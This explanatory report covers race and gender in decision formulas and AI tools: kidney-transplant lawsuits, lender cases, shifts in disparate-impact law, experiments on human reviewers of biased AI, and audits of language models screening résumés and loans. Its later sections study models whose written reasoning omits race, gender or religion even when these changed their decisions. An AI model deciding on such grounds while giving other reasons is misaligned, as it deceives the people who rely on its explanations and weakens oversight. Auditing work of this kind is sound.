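| Welch | Tennessee | Failed, 2025 | State-law claim against UNOS and claims against Vanderbilt survive, February 2025 |
| Holt | Georgia | Allowed to proceed, 2026 | UNOS's request for dismissal denied, February 2026 |

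By September 2026 UNOS was trying to get out of a proposed class action by arguing that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores, according to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*. None of the three rulings decides whether using the multiplier was intentional discrimination.

### Why nobody has sued over the credits

The waiting-time credits also use race openly. HRSA (2024), the federal agency that oversees the transplant network, states that candidates not registered as Black or African American cannot receive them. No lawsuit against the credits appears to have been filed, even after the Harvard ruling. Obscurity can't be the reason, since every kidney transplant hospital has had to apply the policy.

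The closest attacks have been on other transplant policies. The conservative group America First Legal sued federal health agencies in July 2025, but the suit sought documents, according to Washington Examiner's *HHS faces transparency lawsuit over race-focused organ transplant reforms under Biden* (2025). In June 2026, after comments from the same group, the government removed "health equity plans" from a programme that pays hospitals according to their transplant work. The Federalist's *Trump Admin Ends Biden's Organ-Transplant-By-Race Policy* (2026) presents this as the end of race-based eligibility for kidneys, which overstates the change. The plans concerned hospitals' goals for reducing disparities, and the previous administration had called them voluntary. Under the new rule, hospitals are to follow the transplant network's criteria, which still include the credits. The network updated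 its requirements for the credits in September 2025.

The credits are easier to defend than an admissions bonus because each one makes up for a loss documented by an old test result. Opponents of racial preferences often accept this kind of remedy. Do No Harm's *Complaint* (2025), from a group that sues over race-based medical programmes, quotes Justice Scalia's view that individual victims of racial discrimination "should be made whole".

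HRSA limits the waiting-time credits to Black kidney candidates because laboratories did not use a race-based calculation for anyone else. The network never recorded which equation a hospital had used, so it treats a patient's registered race as a proxy for whether the result was multiplied. A rule offering credits to any candidate whose result had been multiplied would not mention race and would reach nearly the same people. A legal challenge is therefore less attractive, because winning might change only the rule's wording. A candidate who moved down the waiting list because of the credits could still claim an injury, though the study of the credits found no significant fall in transplants for other groups.

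### Two lenders

In July 2015 the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man in rural Finland who was trying to buy building materials online. He had no record of missed payments. The company had scored him on his sex, mother tongue, age and place of residence, based on how often people in each group defaulted. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers.

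Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled in March 2018 that this was discrimination. It found that he would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. This was a paired test done on paper, so nobody had to study the company's other customers. The tribunal banned the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000 to enforce the ban. The group figures may well have been accurate, but as in the Los Angeles pension case, accuracy about groups didn't excuse the treatment of one person.

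Earnest, a student-loan company, used the cohort default rate in its model for refinancing loans. This rate is the share of a college's former students who default on their federal loans. The US government publishes it for each college, but an applicant would not know that a lender was using it. The Massachusetts attorney general alleged that its use put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects. In July 2025 Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and to set up testing and oversight of its models.

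The same settlement covered a written rule under which Earnest, until 2023, automatically refused applicants who lacked at least a green card, the US permit for permanent residents. An investigator could object to that rule after reading one line of the lender's policy, whereas the state could object to the default rate only after learning that the model used it and estimating whom it harmed. Unlike the clothing-chain loyalty card, a college's default rate may also help predict whether a graduate will repay, so the lender had a possible defence for using it that it lacked for the green-card rule.

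### Disparate impact in late 2026

Massachusetts could bring its claim without proving that Earnest meant to disadvantage anyone. Such claims, known as disparate impact claims, have become much harder to bring at the federal level. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to give disparate impact the lowest priority in enforcement and to begin repealing rules based on it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates workplace discrimination, decided to close its pending disparate impact cases by the end of September 2025. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules. In July 2026 the consumer finance bureau removed it from its credit rules, and the health department removed it from its own Title VI rules.

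The order's supporters argue that liability for unequal outcomes pushes organisations to balance their results by race, which is itself disparate treatment. *Ricci* is a good example. New Haven threw out a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had passed, partly from fear of a disparate impact suit, and the Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against those who did pass.

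An executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into the employment law in 1991, so workers can still sue, though without help from the commission's investigators. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the Fair Housing Act also allows disparate-impact claims. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to withdraw its rule on these claims, but tenants and borrowers can still rely on the court's ruling. State laws also remain in force.

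The gap between models that include race and models that don't is widest where Title VI was the main protection. Private plaintiffs could not sue under it for disparate impact, so only agencies could enforce that part, and the health department has now stopped doing so. The commercial programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had no race term, so a Black patient whose needs it underestimated would have to prove intent under Title VI, and there is little sign of any. The kidney patients, whose equation included race, can at least get a court to hear their claim.

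### Do the rules reward hiding?

Developers arguably gain a legal advantage by hiding their use of race. Writing down a coefficient for race gives plaintiffs their best evidence, whereas getting a similar effect through a proxy, or through a committee that keeps no scores, does not. The advantage grows as disparate impact enforcement shrinks, because proving intent becomes the only way to challenge hidden use.

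Admitting a past use of race can also create legal risk. UNOS stated publicly that the old calculation had "unfairly delayed care" for many Black patients, and the Tennessee opinion quotes a similar statement from 2022. Welch sued about four months after his surgeon told him about his credit. Lawyers advising the owner of another flawed formula might conclude that it should change the formula quietly.

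Some institutions' behaviour fits the argument. Michigan moved from points to unscored review after *Gratz*, and UNOS now relies on having written nothing about the equation. Jenner & Block's *Healthcare Industry Emerges as the New Front for Anti-DEI Attacks* describes a suit against the drug company Pfizer over a fellowship whose published criteria favoured Black and other minority applicants. Pfizer rewrote the criteria so that anyone could apply. The pretrial tools that Yang and Dobbie studied leave out race, in line with the mainstream legal view, but keep proxies for it.

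These examples show that owners avoid written race terms, but not that they choose proxies to deceive. Refitting a model without those terms produces proxies even if nobody intends it. Michigan's law school also used unscored review before any court had favored it. Some removals of race terms may be corrections.

The law can also discourage developers from removing proxy effects. Yang and Dobbie argue that their methods for doing this satisfy equal protection, because nobody's score depends on their race. But the methods need race data, which would appear in the developer's code, and a plaintiff could point to it. That evidence would not be there if the developer had left the proxies alone.

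Discovery is the most powerful check on concealment. It gave the Harvard plaintiffs records that no applicant could have obtained. A court can also treat efforts to hide a motive as evidence of that motive. Texas Tech settled without any written rule coming to light.

Telling people that a model uses race can also protect a defendant, because it can start the time limit for suing. Welch had one year to sue, and the defendants argued that it had run out long before he did. UNOS said its press releases and news coverage should have alerted him. The judge said that a patient on a waiting list expects to wait and has no reason to suspect discrimination by a doctor. The year therefore started in December 2023, when Welch's surgeon told him about the multiplier. If Vanderbilt had explained it to him in 2018, he might have been too late. Publishing the formula in a journal did not protect the defendants,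 because Welch had not read it.

Regulators can examine a model without waiting for a victim to notice discrimination, as Massachusetts did with Earnest. An audit or a settlement can also require future testing, which a damages award usually doesn't.

Each of these checks has limits. Discovery begins only after someone has enough evidence to file a plausible complaint, and the Harvard case took nine years. Fagan notes that many employers require arbitration, which makes it harder for workers to sue as a group. Settlements often leave the facts untested, and the federal agencies best placed to inspect lenders and hospitals for disparate impact have stopped looking for it. So the claim that the rules reward hiding the use of race or sex seems roughly right for a private company if federal agencies no longer check it for disparate impact and its applicants can't see one another's results. The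 claim is weaker for a public university that must answer records requests, or for a lender in a state with an active attorney general.

Fagan thinks formulas still have an advantage over committees, because a plaintiff can inspect code but not what a committee member was thinking. He worries that a university could make its choices in secret and then construct an innocent-looking formula that reproduces them. He would require the university to announce its formula before it sees any applications, or to commit to the same one for several years. A university that complied would lose its best means of hiding a preference and give its opponents a document like the one that helped defeat Michigan's college in court.

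## What reviewers do when shown that a model uses gender

Courts and regulators usually examine a model after it has made thousands of decisions. A loan officer or recruiter who uses the model every day may see much sooner that it relies on gender, and can often overrule it. In the employment service case, Austria's Federal Administrative Court treated the power to overrule the model as a real safeguard.

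In experiments, researchers give people advice from a biased model, vary how much of its workings they can see, and record what they decide. Reviewers tend to notice the bias when gender itself is displayed and to miss it when the model uses a proxy. Even those who notice it often don't correct it.

### Gender, or a women's college

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 350 Americans from an online panel to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. The loans were real and came from Prosper, a website for small personal loans. American lenders may not consider gender, so the records didn't include it. The researchers invented a gender for each applicant so that 60% of the men but only 40% of the women repaid on time. Some models used this gender directly. Others used the applicant's university, also invented,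 and attending one of the several women's colleges was a proxy for being a woman.

Demographic parity means that a model accepts people from different groups at the same rate. Goyal and colleagues measure it by dividing women's acceptance rate by men's, regardless of who would have repaid. A ratio of 1 is perfect parity, and a lower ratio means that women are accepted less often than men. In each round, a reviewer judged five men and five women. The model predicted on-time repayment for three of the men and two of the women, so its ratio was 40% divided by 60%, or about 0.67. Under a common test in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of disparate impact. The hypothetical lender's plain score approved 50 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men, a ratio of 0.83, so it would pass.

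Each reviewer assessed two rounds of ten applicants. Some saw only the model's prediction. Others also saw an explanation, a bar chart of how far each fact about the applicant had pushed the prediction towards "complete" or "late". After the first round, the researchers told everyone that the model had failed the 0.8 test. Some of the reviewers working with a college-based model also saw a chart of which colleges women mostly attend. The others working with that model got only a general warning that a model can discriminate through proxies, such as zip code for race.

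In the first round, reviewers who saw explanations rated the gender-based model 0.89 points less fair, on a five-point scale, than reviewers who didn't. Yet they accepted 13 percentage points fewer women and about as many men, so parity was 0.13 lower.

With the college-based model, explanations made no clear difference to the fairness rating. Reviewers still accepted 7 points fewer women, and parity fell by 0.10. Some wrote that an applicant from a women's college hadn't gone to a good college, a judgment they got from the model. The researchers suggest that an explanation gives people a ready-made reason to agree.

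Reviewers who saw no explanations made much the same decisions after learning that the model had failed the test. When they also learned which colleges were linked to women, they rated the model less fair, but the number of women they accepted did not clearly rise. They knew about the bias but couldn't see where it had affected a particular applicant.

Reviewers who had both explanations and full disclosure did rate the college-based model less fair than in the first round, by 0.66 points. They also accepted 10 percentage points more women, and parity rose by 0.16. The table shows all the comparisons, with "no clear change" marking differences that could be due to chance.

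| What reviewers received | Compared with | Gender-based model: rated less fair? | Gender-based model: parity | College-based model: rated less fair? | College-based model: parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Reviewers without them | Yes | Fell by 0.13 | No | Fell by 0.10 |
| Test result, no explanations | Their own first round | No | No clear change | No | No clear change |
| Test result and college chart, no explanations | Their own first round | Not tested | Not tested | Yes | No clear change |
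| Test result, with explanations | Their own first round | No further change | No clear change | Yes | Rose by 0.10 |
| Test result and college chart, with explanations | Their own first round | Not tested | Not tested | Yes | Rose by 0.16 |
| Explanations and all available disclosures | Reviewers with neither | Yes | No clear change | Yes | No clear change |

The 0.16 gain in parity started from a low point because explanations had already made these reviewers' decisions less equal. Their parity ended only 0.03 higher than that of reviewers who had seen neither explanations nor disclosures, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So a lender that introduced both at once could expect better-informed staff, but not more equal lending. Practice may also explain part of the change between rounds, since every group saw some disclosure in the second round.

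In every condition the reviewers' decisions were more equal than the model's own, so human review did help. But some people deferred to the model whatever they learned. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". That view had some basis in this experiment, because the researchers had built the data so that women repaid late more often. By their estimate, explanations made decisions about 4 points more accurate with the gender-based model and 2 points with the college-based one. A lender interested only in repayment might therefore prefer the decisions that reviewers made with explanations. The experiment tests whether people move towards equal acceptance, not whether they catch mistakes.

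### The same advice with different words highlighted

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, separated the effect of a model's explanation from the effect of its advice. They had 600 online participants read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher, with a small bonus for every right answer. Two models gave identical recommendations on all 14, but one relied on job-related words such as "faculty" and "kindergarten" and the other on gendered words. These included pronouns and "husband", but also words like "dance" and "engineering" that are only associated with one gender. Participants saw biographies with one model's important words highlighted, or with no highlighting.

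The recommendations were wrong for six people, always in line with gender stereotypes. The models mistook three female professors for teachers and three male teachers for professors.

| | No highlighting | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overridden | 40.4% | 39.0% | 43.5% |
| Overrides that fixed an error (share of all decisions) | 25.0% | 23.0% | 25.7% |
| Overrides that created an error (share of all decisions) | 15.5% | 16.0% | 17.8% |
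| Correct decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Women professors taken for teachers | 41.3% | 41.1% | 36.6% |
| Men professors taken for teachers | 21.9% | 17.0% | 26.9% |

People overrode the model 4.5 percentage points more often when they saw gendered words than when they saw job-related ones. The extra overrides included about two new mistakes for every three corrections, and the differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 8 times out of 14 (57%), and none of the groups did much better.

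Without highlighting, participants were 19 percentage points more likely to misclassify a professor as a teacher if the professor was a woman. Highlighting gendered words cut that gap to about 10 points, while highlighting job-related words widened it to 24. About half of the narrowing came from fewer mistakes about women and the other half from more mistakes about men. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the goal is to equalize errors or to reduce them for each person.

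Participants rated the model with job-related words 3.5 out of 5 for fairness and the model with gendered words 2.5, although both gave the same advice. Those who thought their model least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% among those who thought it fairest. Good and bad overrides rose together in both groups, so a sense of unfairness made people more willing to overrule the model but no better at judging when to do so.

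This gives a model's owner an incentive to use a proxy that looks relevant to the job, because it attracts less resistance than an open reference to gender, even if the decisions are the same. Lakkaraju and Bastani similarly found, in a 2020 paper, that people trusted a model more when its explanation left out race and gender. A reviewer would probably question the use of the clothing-chain loyalty card, but a college's default rate, which Earnest used, looks like sound lending practice.

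### Race and the price of a room

Wang, Liang and Yin (2023), in *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, tested race instead of gender. Their 459 online workers acted as travel agents, bidding for one-night stays in New York on behalf of clients with a fixed budget. A bid succeeded only if it reached the host's secret asking price, and lower successful bids earned the worker more, so workers had to guess the price. The listings were real ones from Airbnb, where Black hosts charged less than white hosts even for similar listings, an average of $135 against $162.

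Some workers bid without help. Others saw price predictions from a model with low or high racial bias, and half of them also saw explanations that coloured each fact about the listing by whether it raised or lowered the predicted price. The high-bias model's explanations showed that having a Black host lowered the predicted price.

Workers without a model bid about the same for Black and white hosts. With the high-bias model, the typical worker bid less for Black hosts, by about 8% of the client's budget, or $16 on a budget of $200. With the low-bias model, the gap was under half a percent. Explanations widened the typical gap between two nearly identical listings, one with a Black host and one with a white host, from zero to 3.6% of the budget. When the high-bias model suggested a lower price than people would have offered unaided, workers also lowered their bids toward its suggestion more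 for Black hosts than for white ones.

As in the loan experiment, the model had learned a real pattern in the data, and workers earned money by guessing accurately. Seeing race on the screen may have shown them what gave the model its advantage. The result might have been different if workers had been rewarded for equal treatment or faced a penalty for unequal treatment.

The workers then did ten more tasks without the model. The racial gap disappeared, and the five groups no longer differed significantly. Goyal and colleagues cite this study as showing that the unfair decisions continued after the model was removed, but Wang and colleagues found the reverse. The result does not rule out lasting effects in a real job. Workers had used the model for only ten bids and had no feedback until the end, so they had little reason to think the model's pattern was worth copying.

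### A display that seemed to help

A newer experiment had better results. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, had 48 online participants grant or deny parole to people whose profiles came from the Broward County data, altered so that neither race nor sex was related to a person's record or later offending. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and on white candidates was 27 points when participants had no help, 17 when they saw an AI's recommendation, and 11 when they also saw a chart of the size and direction of the AI's ethnic bias and how much each input contributed to it.

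However, participants made 8 decisions in the first condition, 16 in the second and 32 in the third. Someone who judges only four Black and four white candidates will often do much better on one group by luck. The last column of the table below shows the average gap that luck alone would produce for an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time, which is about these participants' accuracy.

| Condition | Decisions each | Accuracy gap by race | Accuracy gap by sex | Gap expected from luck |
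|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 27 points | 24 points | 27 points |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 17 points | 17 points | 19 points |
| Recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11 points | 11 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation beforehand that the unequal numbers would not distort the results significantly. But the results are too close to what chance would produce for that to be reassuring, and the study gives little evidence that the chart made anyone fairer. The charts were randomly generated and the recommendations were right exactly half the time, so the chart could not help participants spot bad advice. The idea may still be good, and repeating the study with equal numbers of decisions would be a cheap way to test it.

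### Recruiters, bankers and clinicians

Most of these participants had never approved a loan or released a prisoner. The closest test on professionals is *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), from the European Commission's research centre. Its participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either for a job or for a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier completed timed sums or decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

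Some professionals decided alone, some with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some with a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and showed them its marks for each characteristic. A professional might see two pluses beside "male" and two minuses beside "female".

The use of gender here was about as visible as it can be, yet the professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences. Before seeing any applicants, 51% of the professionals said they favoured men, while Germans preferred German applicants and Italians preferred Italian ones.

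In later interviews, participants said that they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two clashed, which suggests that a professional may see the bias clearly and regard it as somebody else's responsibility. They also asked for better guidance on when to override an AI. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary of the research, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough and may even perpetuate discrimination. Every user of the generic AI received the warning and the marks, so there was no comparison group to show whether that information made a difference.

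Clinicians seem susceptible too. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people summaries of calls to a crisis line about men in mental distress. For each call, participants chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers varied the man's race and whether the summary identified him as Muslim.

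Without AI, neither the clinicians nor the other participants treated Black and white men differently. When a biased model recommended what to do, the odds that a clinician would call the police were 54% higher for a Black man than for a white man with the same summary, and the odds for other participants were 55% higher. *BiasLab* (2026) describes a similar pattern in hiring, where people who had chosen equally across racial groups on their own picked the candidates a biased AI favoured up to 90% of the time.

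Adam and colleagues also found that neither clinicians nor others showed a racial gap when the same biased model only flagged a call for risk of violence, without saying what to do. This change in wording worked even though participants did not learn that the model was biased. The result is specific to a choice between two actions, and the summaries stated the man's race openly, which may have made participants more wary.

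### Whether people accept race or gender as an input

A score that leaves out sex can overstate the risk women pose, as the Broward figures suggest, yet the experiments so far treat the use of race or gender as something to resist. In *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021) asked the American public, computer scientists and lawyers what they thought of tools that use race or gender to judge whether a defendant is safe to release before trial.

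In a control group of 126 members of the public who were given no further information, 90% of those asked about race preferred a tool that ignores it, and 65% of those asked about gender preferred a tool that ignores it. These shares are approximate because the group was small. Other respondents first read a short argument. For race, they read that ignoring it could hurt Black defendants because police arrest Black men for minor offences that they overlook in white men. According to this argument, three past arrests are therefore weaker evidence that a Black man is dangerous, and a tool that ignores race will overestimate his danger. For gender, they read that women are much less likely than men to commit violent crimes, including after release, so a tool that ignores gender will overestimate the danger from women.

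After reading the passage, the public no longer clearly preferred either kind of tool. Answers from 209 computer scientists and 249 lawyers shifted by similar amounts. This surprised the researchers because lawyers have been among the strongest advocates of leaving such characteristics out.

Another group saw invented release figures. The tool that ignored race always released half of the defendants of each race, while the tool that used race released anywhere from 30% to 70% of Black defendants. Support for using race rose with the share of Black defendants it would release. When people explained their views in their own words, they mostly called the use of race immoral, and hardly anyone mentioned results. But when Nyarko and colleagues made them choose between two arguments for ignoring race or gender, between a quarter and a third picked the one about protecting a disadvantaged group.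 These respondents accounted for much of the change in support.

An earlier survey of 100 online workers, which Nyarko and colleagues describe, found that accuracy had a similar effect. Only 21% thought it fair to use race in such a tool, but 42% did if race made its predictions more accurate. For gender, the share rose from 26% to 55%. A slight majority of that sample would therefore have supported the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision to accept the use of sex in COMPAS on grounds of accuracy.

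The passages in the main experiment gave only one side of the argument. Participants did not read a reply, such as the objection that a tool should not judge one woman by what other women have done, or learn how either tool would affect public safety. The results show that arguments can sway many people who oppose such inputs, but not where opinion would settle after a public debate.

*Bias is not colour blind* (Amsterdam School of Economics, 2025) reports on hiring experiments by Hagai Rabinovitch, Linh Vu and Shaul Shalvi, who asked whether people avoid correcting for bias to protect their image. Participants often chose not to learn candidates' gender or race, although they knew that ignoring it would make their decisions more biased and less accurate. A reviewer with the same preference may not welcome a chart showing how a model treats women.

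### How far volunteers can stand in for judges, doctors and regulators

Direct comparisons give little support to the common objection that trained people would do better in such studies. Clinicians followed biased recommendations about as much as other people did, lawyers' opinions shifted about as much as the public's, and European recruiters and bankers followed an AI they knew used gender. Kidney specialists were also slow to object to a race term they could see.

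Volunteers are a weaker guide to how well professionals spot proxies. An experienced loan officer may know which colleges admit only women, and may have seen enough applicants from them to doubt a low score, so the loan experiment may understate what a professional would notice. But the officer is unlikely to know how every college's default rate varies with the race of its students, so professionals would probably miss less familiar proxies, as the volunteers did.

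The experiments also leave out most of what a judge or doctor has at stake. No applicant could appeal, no newspaper could report the decision, and the participants never met the person they were judging. These pressures could make a professional more careful, or more willing to agree with the model, since a mistake is easier to defend if the official tool recommended it. Judges see some defendants in person and may have firm habits, whereas the volunteers in the rental and crisis-line experiments treated the groups alike until a model was introduced. None of the studies recruited judges, and none lasted long enough to show the effects of using the same tool for years. Daish and colleagues cite other research in which people picked up an AI's biases by working with it.

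A regulator's job is even less like what the people in these studies did. The loan reviewers saw only one applicant at a time, and Goyal and colleagues point out that a reviewer who wanted to accept more women had to guess which of them most deserved it. A regulator with the same chart of colleges could order the lender to take the college out of the model, without having to choose between the women.

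## How language models' reliance on race or gender is detected

A lender can drop the applicant's college from a scoring formula because the formula has a separate input for it. A language model has no separate inputs. An employer who uses one to screen applicants gives it the whole résumé and asks whether to interview the person.

A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic involving billions of weights. The same weights process names, job titles and dates, so nobody can pick out a single weight that handles race or gender. The effect of a first name can also change with the job, the wording of the request and the rest of the résumé, whereas the 2009 kidney equation always multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.159.

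Removing names from résumés doesn't remove every sign of race or gender. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added one line about belonging to a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. The models favoured applicants linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over applicants linked to Georgetown and Emory, which are in the same two cities and have broadly similar academic standing. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) also tested cultural hints that remain in anonymised résumés. For many models, the differences between groups were larger when the model scored each résumé than when it chose between two.

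An outsider can look for reliance on race or gender by changing the race or gender and comparing the model's answers, by reading its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers), or by examining the numbers inside the model.

### Changing the name

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran paired tests on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real American job adverts. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. The model answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

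Only the pairs with different answers show an effect of the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The difference, 510, is 2.12% of all pairs. If the name made no difference, the 1,396 disagreements should split about evenly, and McNemar's test measures how far they depart from that:

(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

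Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so luck is not a plausible explanation for 186.

Nine of the later models favoured Black names, by up to 3 percentage points, four showed no clear gap, and none significantly favoured white names. Ten of the twelve later models tested on gender favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender. For comparison, large American employers in a field experiment favoured white names by 1.6 points.

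Which group a model favours can depend on what it is asked. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate a salary for 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions with different signs of gender and ethnicity. All five gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. But the male versions also used phrases such as "technical lead" where the female versions had "people manager", which may suggest different jobs as well as different genders. In a smaller test on 300 résumés, they kept the phrases the same and changed only the name, title and pronouns. Being male still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert. An employer who tested only interview decisions could therefore miss a gap in pay.

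A test with realistic detail can also show a gap that a simple test doesn't. Karvonen and Marks told every model not to discriminate, using four different wordings. With a short request, the gaps were under 2 points in the four models whose weights anyone can download. When they added a company's name and location, and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap in favour of Black applicants rose from 2 to 11 points in one model, Mistral Small 24B.

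GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points under the same conditions when they could answer only "yes" or "no". The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned first, and came back when the models were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The culture description came from Meta and included phrases about diversity, but removing those phrases left the gaps about the same size. A test that finds no gap is therefore good evidence only about the request it used.

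The choice of cases also matters, because a test made up of obvious ones will make almost any model look fair. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested eleven models on 15 emergencies. Six involved violence in progress, such as a stabbing, and in those cases changing a person's race, gender or religious appearance made almost no difference. The measured bias came from the other nine, where the threat was unclear.

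By varying a prompt enough times, a tester can estimate something like a coefficient without looking inside the model. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) varied the age, gender and race of people making requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in English and Dutch, then fitted a formula to the answers. When the prompt stated these characteristics explicitly, the coefficient for being female was positive, and 25-year-olds did better than 65-year-olds. The formula only summarises the models' answers to those requests, and the models don't use it to decide.

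### What the written reasoning leaves out

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automatic search for unverbalized biases, which are factors that change a model's decisions but don't appear as reasons in its chain of thought. They ran it on seven models from Google, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Alibaba. The models decided whether to interview each of 1,336 job applicants, approve each of 2,500 loans and admit each of 1,500 students.

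Another language model first reads 30 sample applications and lists factors that might affect a decision, such as gender, religion or writing style. It has no access to the tested model's answers, so it can't choose factors to fit them. A second model then writes two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without. A further check removed the 42% of candidate factors whose rewrites also changed something else.

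The tested model decides on both versions, and McNemar's test checks whether the decisions that differ between the two mostly differ in one direction. The search tries 30 to 190 factors per model, so a few would pass an ordinary 5% test by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divided the 5% by the number of factors. With 100 factors, each must pass at 0.05%. To save money, the search starts with about 200 applications, doubles the number at each stage, and stops early when the evidence for a factor is very strong or the factor has almost no chance of passing.

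Finally, a language model reads the reasoning behind the flipped decisions. If the factor appears as a reason in more than 30% of them, the search drops it as already disclosed. Repeating a fact from the application doesn't count as giving a reason, but dismissing the fact as irrelevant does. This checker agreed with human readers 84% of the time, and most of its mistakes were finding a reason where the human readers found none.

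The table shows how many models had an unverbalized preference and how far it moved acceptance rates.

| Task | Favoured women | Shift, in points | Favoured racial or ethnic minorities | Shift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 of 7 models | 2.8 to 5.1 | 5 of 7 models | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Loans | 5 of 7 models | 1.5 to 2.8 | 2 of 7 models | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Admissions | 3 of 7 models | 2.6 to 6.0 | 4 of 7 models | 2.6 to 5.8 |

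No model had an unverbalized preference for men or for the majority group. The search also found factors that a tester might not have thought of. One model favoured applicants who spoke Spanish for a job that didn't require it, and two favoured loan applications written in a formal style.

Arcuschin and colleagues call the effect sizes they report lower bounds because their strict threshold hides borderline effects. That is a good reason to think their list of biases is incomplete, but it doesn't make the reported sizes too low. A search that reports only what passes a strict test, and stops when the evidence looks strong, tends to overestimate effect sizes, because an effect is more likely to pass when chance has made it look larger.

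In the loan task, adding one sentence about the applicant's religion could change Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model treated the same debt as a decisive problem in one version of an application and as outweighed by good credit in the other. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and religion appeared as a reason in 12.4% of the decisions that changed.

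The 12.4% may understate how often the reasoning mentioned religion when religion changed the decision. Models answer with some randomness, so two versions can get different decisions by chance. The published figures imply about 350 flipped decisions, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. If chance produced the 130, it probably produced about as many in the other direction, which leaves around 90 flips caused by religion. Religion appeared as a reason in about 43 flips, so the reasoning may have mentioned it in up to half of the decisions that religion changed.

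Ethnicity is a clearer case. One applicant was a janitor with a stated income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 found the income implausible for a janitor, suggested possible fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the same figure "a strong income level" and approved the loan. Across the test, minority applicants gained 6 points, and the model gave ethnicity as a reason in only 1.7% of the flips. The same calculation gives about 90 flips due to ethnicity and only two or three in which the model mentioned it.

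One racial factor came up in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary answers, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. Grok's reasoning might infer from an applicant's name that she was probably from a minority. In admissions it sometimes counted this in the applicant's favour, and in loans it wrote that such facts were irrelevant. Because Grok mentioned race so openly, it has few entries in the results, but that doesn't mean it relied on race less. The search treats a dismissal as disclosure, so it would miss a model that called race irrelevant but still gave it some weight.

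Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning of three models for mentions of race and gender in cases where they had already measured a gap between groups. Neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which favoured Black and female applicants by 10 to 11 points in one setting. Its reasoning mentioned neither race nor gender for any of the 63 résumés whose outcome changed with the applicant's race or gender. They suggest that written reasoning may be more reliable on hard problems, where the model needs the steps to reach an answer. A résumé, by contrast, nearly always contains a respectable reason for either decision.

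### Looking inside the model

Someone with the weights can examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a text. Karvonen and Marks ran open models on invented scenarios that differed in the person's race or gender, and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, a pattern of numbers that is stronger for one group than for the other. They then shifted the activations for every new résumé to the midpoint between the two averages along that direction.

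Suppose texts about white people average 6 along the race direction and texts about Black people average 2. The method sets every résumé's value along that direction to 4 and leaves its other numbers unchanged. This resembles averaging sex out of insurance prices, except that nobody has to record applicants' race.

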